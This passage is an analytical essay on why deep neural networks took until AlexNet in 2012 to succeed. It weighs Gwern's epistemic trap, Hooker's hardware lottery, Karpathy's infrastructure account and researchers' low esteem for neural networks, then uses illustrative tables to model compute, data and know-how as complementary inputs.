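If Gwern is right, small groups with cheap cards should have learned faster in 2006–2012 than organisations with expensive clusters, and they largely did. Toronto made its training dozens of times faster in two years, mostly through better methods and code. Google trained a network on 16,000 cores that was far less accurate than AlexNet, though its main aim was to learn without labels. Google's experiment also counts against the third premise, at least by 2011, since a large company paid for a very expensive neural network before AlexNet's success.

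Gwern's account is weakest on datasets. ImageNet was created before the method that made the most of it, and for unrelated reasons, whereas Gwern claims that the right methods come first and justify creating the necessary data.

Gwern also explains why neural networks looked so poor for so long. With little data and a slow computer, researchers get the best results by building in their own knowledge of the problem. A general method that learns everything from examples does worst under those conditions, so it attracts few researchers and continues to look useless. Gwern calls this an epistemic trap, which ends only when computing becomes so cheap that someone with a single graphics card can set records. The poor results of convolutional networks on Caltech-101 fit this explanation well.

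Gwern draws a much stronger conclusion from the trap, that deep learning could not have arrived decades early. Gwern argues that inventing convolution in the 1970s or back-propagation in the 1950s would have sped things up only a little, because there was so little anyone could have trained, and adds that residual connections, which became famous in 2015, had already appeared in the 1980s to no effect. The argument is persuasive against a gain of decades, since one AlexNet run would have taken about 60,000 years on the workstation that trained LeCun's 1989 network. But it doesn't rule out a gain of three or five years, and gaming cards that could hold AlexNet were on sale from the end of 2006.

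In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern notes that the roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated decades earlier that computing would become cheap enough for primitive, insect-level prototypes only in the 2010s. Moravec's forecast is better evidence than an explanation made afterwards, but it is one success among many predictions about AI. Gwern also concedes in an earlier draft that such appeals to future computers sounded more like wishful thinking than good science at the time.

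### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Deep neural networks are her main example of an idea that lost this lottery for decades. Most of their components existed by 1989, but she argues that the computers of the day were very poorly suited to multiplying matrices because their general-purpose CPUs fetched numbers from memory through a single channel. Specialised machines could have helped, but they were too expensive to develop without a consumer market. Graphics cards had such a market and happened to do the kind of arithmetic neural networks need. She concludes that incompatible hardware explains a large part of the delay.

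Hooker's account of specialised machines matches the experience of the Microsoft group, which warned in 2005 that such projects usually end badly. She goes too far in writing that it simply was not possible to train networks with many layers on CPUs. Cireşan's deep digit networks could have learned on one in a few days, and Microsoft later trained a network of AlexNet's type without any graphics cards. CPUs discouraged such work by making it slow and expensive, but they did not prevent it. Hooker's comparison of Google's 16,000 cores with a later system of two CPU cores and four GPUs also exaggerates the gap, since Coates and colleagues used three servers with twelve GPUs to repeat the experiment.

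On this theory, interest in neural networks should have taken off soon after late 2006, when Nvidia's CUDA platform made its graphics cards programmable in C. A few groups did respond quickly, and speech recognition researchers followed within about three years, but vision researchers switched to neural networks only after suitable hardware had been in millions of homes for five years. According to Understanding AI, CUDA downloads peaked in 2009 and then fell until 2012, the year of AlexNet.

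Hooker answers that a breakthrough needs several conditions at once, and suitable hardware is only one of them. She takes the idea from the opening of *Anna Karenina*, where a happy marriage needs many things to go right and one failure is enough to ruin it. This makes her hardware lottery theory consistent with the record, but the theory then explains less of it. In *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024) accept that cheap computing was a key condition. But they call the hardware lottery an obviously incomplete explanation, and point to the many other innovations behind the results of 2010–2012.

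The word "lottery" also suggests that a different idea might have won on different machines. The hardware did favour convolutional networks. Sutskever agrees that ImageNet and a convolutional network were "a great fit for GPUs", and Microsoft's engineers had found that support vector machines ran poorly on them. But the Amsterdam team used a GPU with hand-designed features in the 2011 contest, and no system of that kind came close to AlexNet. Hooker admits that it is hard to model how an idea would have done on other hardware.

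Her essay also describes software as a second lottery. Into the 1990s, most AI researchers worked in Lisp and Prolog, which were designed for logical rules and were awkward for neural networks. Better tools came with Matlab in 1992 and with Lush and Torch in 2002. The lack of good tools may help to explain the delay in the 1990s, but it can't explain the delay after 2006, because the missing software by then was fast convolution code for GPUs, which one good programmer could write in months.

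### Karpathy's thousands of engineers

After rebuilding LeCun's 1989 network, Andrej Karpathy argued in a post about the nature of progress that LeCun would have recognised AlexNet's design and training algorithm in 1989, so they can't account for the leap. He credits the engineers who had since made chips faster and hard drives bigger, and who had built Google's image search, Mechanical Turk, GPUs and CUDA. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton then did what he calls the "final assembly". He attributes the breakthrough to tens of thousands of small discoveries rather than a single great one.

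AlexNet, like James Watt's steam engine, depended on technology that another industry had developed for its own purposes. AlexNet used graphics cards made for gaming. Watt's engine lost pressure because nobody could make a cylinder that fitted the piston closely enough, until John Wilkinson applied a technique he had developed for boring cannon.

If infrastructure determines the timing of progress, several groups should reach the last step at about the same time, because the same parts become available to everyone. The record is consistent with this. Groups in Lugano and Toronto developed fast convolutional networks in parallel, and LeCun apparently saw the same opportunity on ImageNet. Speech recognition also switched to neural networks in the same few years.

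The dates of the components Karpathy lists fit his account less well. Image search, Mechanical Turk and large enough hard disks all existed by the end of 2005, and only GPUs and CUDA arrived late enough to have held up a project in 2006. "Final assembly" also understates the importance of a year of tuning and some exceptionally fast code. In Karpathy's own experiment, modern methods more than halved the 1989 network's error without any new infrastructure, which shows that a recognisable design can still lack the details that make it work.

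Karpathy finds it hard to name any one thing that anyone could have done to make AlexNet happen ten years earlier, beyond supporting the large organisations that gradually improve shared hardware and software. He is probably right about 2002, but the same answer would be strange for 2009, when a student with a good graphics card, a program for training convolutional networks and access to ImageNet would have made more difference than another round of general improvements.

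### Low esteem and too few people

Another explanation is that researchers could have succeeded sooner if more of them had tried. Reviewers and senior scientists had a low opinion of neural networks, so few students worked on them, and a small community discovers things slowly. Leech and colleagues list several causes of this low opinion. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had proved that shallow networks could not express complex tasks, which turned much of two generations away from the subject. Minsky once told a speaker that neural networks were "an idea with no future". Malik recalls a joke that putting the words "neural networks" in a title lowered a paper's chances at NIPS.

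Mistaken theory reinforced the prejudice. LeCun told Communications of the ACM that people believed training would get stuck in local minima, settings of the weights that no small change can improve even though much better settings exist elsewhere. Leech and colleagues add that people misapplied statistical theory to conclude that large networks were bound to overfit, and so kept to models with few weights. The worry about overfitting had some basis, given the small datasets of the 2000s.

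If researchers held neural networks in low esteem, we would expect them to have neglected informative experiments that needed few resources, and they neglected several. Cireşan's test on digits and the test of triphone states in speech were both of this kind, and both came years later than they could have. The most direct example in vision is the refusal of LeCun's students, if Hinton remembers it correctly.

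A shortage of people willing to risk a year on neural networks explains AlexNet's timing better than a lack of money does. The hardware was cheap, and Microsoft, Google and a Swiss innovation fund all paid for neural network research before 2012.

It is also unclear how much the low opinion of neural networks caused their poor results and how much it resulted from them. In Gwern's trap it does both. The reaction to AlexNet suggests that researchers changed their minds once they had evidence. Malik and Andrew Zisserman, whom Hinton counts among his most vigorous opponents, accepted the result at once, and within about a year Zisserman's group was building better networks than Toronto's. If the field had been open-minded but equally short of data, researchers would still have seen convolutional networks do worse than other methods on the photographs they cared about.

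### When each ingredient needs the others

Each of these arguments is partly right, and they conflict mainly when one factor is presented as the only one missing. Hsu writes of neural networks, large datasets and GPUs that "each of these needed the other". Economists call such inputs complements, meaning that more of one helps little without enough of the others.

A simplified example shows how this affects the idea of a binding constraint. Suppose that a breakthrough needs fast computers, labelled data and a recipe for using them, and that nobody can start searching for the recipe until the computers and data are available. Both arrive in 2010, and the search takes two years.

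| What changes | Year of the breakthrough | Years gained |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2012 | 0 |
| Computers arrive in 2005 | 2012 | 0 |
| Data arrive in 2005 | 2012 | 0 |
| Someone supplies the recipe in 2005 | 2010 | 2 |
| Computers and data both arrive in 2005 | 2007 | 5 |
| All three arrive in 2005 | 2005 | 7 |

Changing one ingredient at a time makes know-how look like the binding constraint, because having it earlier would have saved two of the seven years, while having either the computers or the data alone earlier would have saved none. But these separate gains don't add up to seven years, so there is no correct way to divide the delay among the three. Someone who assumes that the data already existed will blame the computers, and vice versa.

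In practice, the ingredients could partly substitute for one another. A slower graphics card could finish the training in a month instead of a week, and a faster one could partly make up for a poor activation function. Having one ingredient earlier would therefore usually have helped, though less than its advocates expect. A reader's comment on Understanding AI's article adds that if the components really did not work until someone combined them, the sceptics who judged them separately were right about what they saw.

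Unlike compute and data, the recipe is tiny once somebody has it. Leech and colleagues cite a calculation by Arora and Zhang of how much a researcher who knew the best practices of 2011 would have to be told to train an ImageNet network with 95% accuracy, presumably allowing five guesses per image. That accuracy is far better than AlexNet's. The complete instructions, including every setting, fit into 1,032 bits, less than a text message. These instructions could have saved years of work, but nobody could have written them without the experiments.

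### How cheap computing produces know-how and a wish for data

Suppose that finding the recipe takes sixty full training runs, each planned after seeing the result of the last. This example treats the length of the search as fixed, though in reality it depends on the computer. The table uses the running times from the cost calculations and assumes that code and images are ready from the start.

| Cards | Search starts | Time per run | Sixty runs finished |
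|---|---|---|---|
| One GeForce 8800 GTX | November 2006 | 52 days | Mid-2015 |
| One GeForce GTX 280 | June 2008 | 29 days | Spring 2013 |
| Two GeForce GTX 580s | November 2010 | 5.5 days | Autumn 2011 |

In the table, the researcher who starts first finishes last. Real researchers would buy several cards, replace them with newer ones and try out ideas on small networks, so they would gain more from an early start. But the table shows why know-how about large networks accumulated so quickly after 2010. Gundlach and colleagues also found that some methods show their advantage only at scale, so researchers with slow computers can miss good ideas as well as take longer to search for them. In this sense, part of the apparent shortage of know-how came from a shortage of computing a few years earlier.

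The ingredient in short supply can also change again. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and expects another age of research from 2026. So even Sutskever, who was sure in 2011 that size would bring success, doesn't regard it as the permanent answer.

Faster computers can similarly create a demand for data, because a network that trains in hours soon learns all it can from a small dataset. Uetz and Behnke had to assemble their own set of photographs for their GPU network, and Cireşan gained very little from larger networks on CIFAR-10. Once Sutskever believed that big networks would train, he first thought about where to find the images.

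Li's reasons for building ImageNet had nothing to do with GPUs. But if fast programmable cards had existed in 2005, results on small collections might have persuaded someone to gather a million labelled photographs by 2007. In that case, the breakthrough in the first example would have come in 2009, and having faster computers early would have brought it forward by three years instead of none. A million labelled photographs in 2005 would have given researchers a reason to want faster chips, but would hardly have made those chips arrive sooner, because people who played computer games paid for them.
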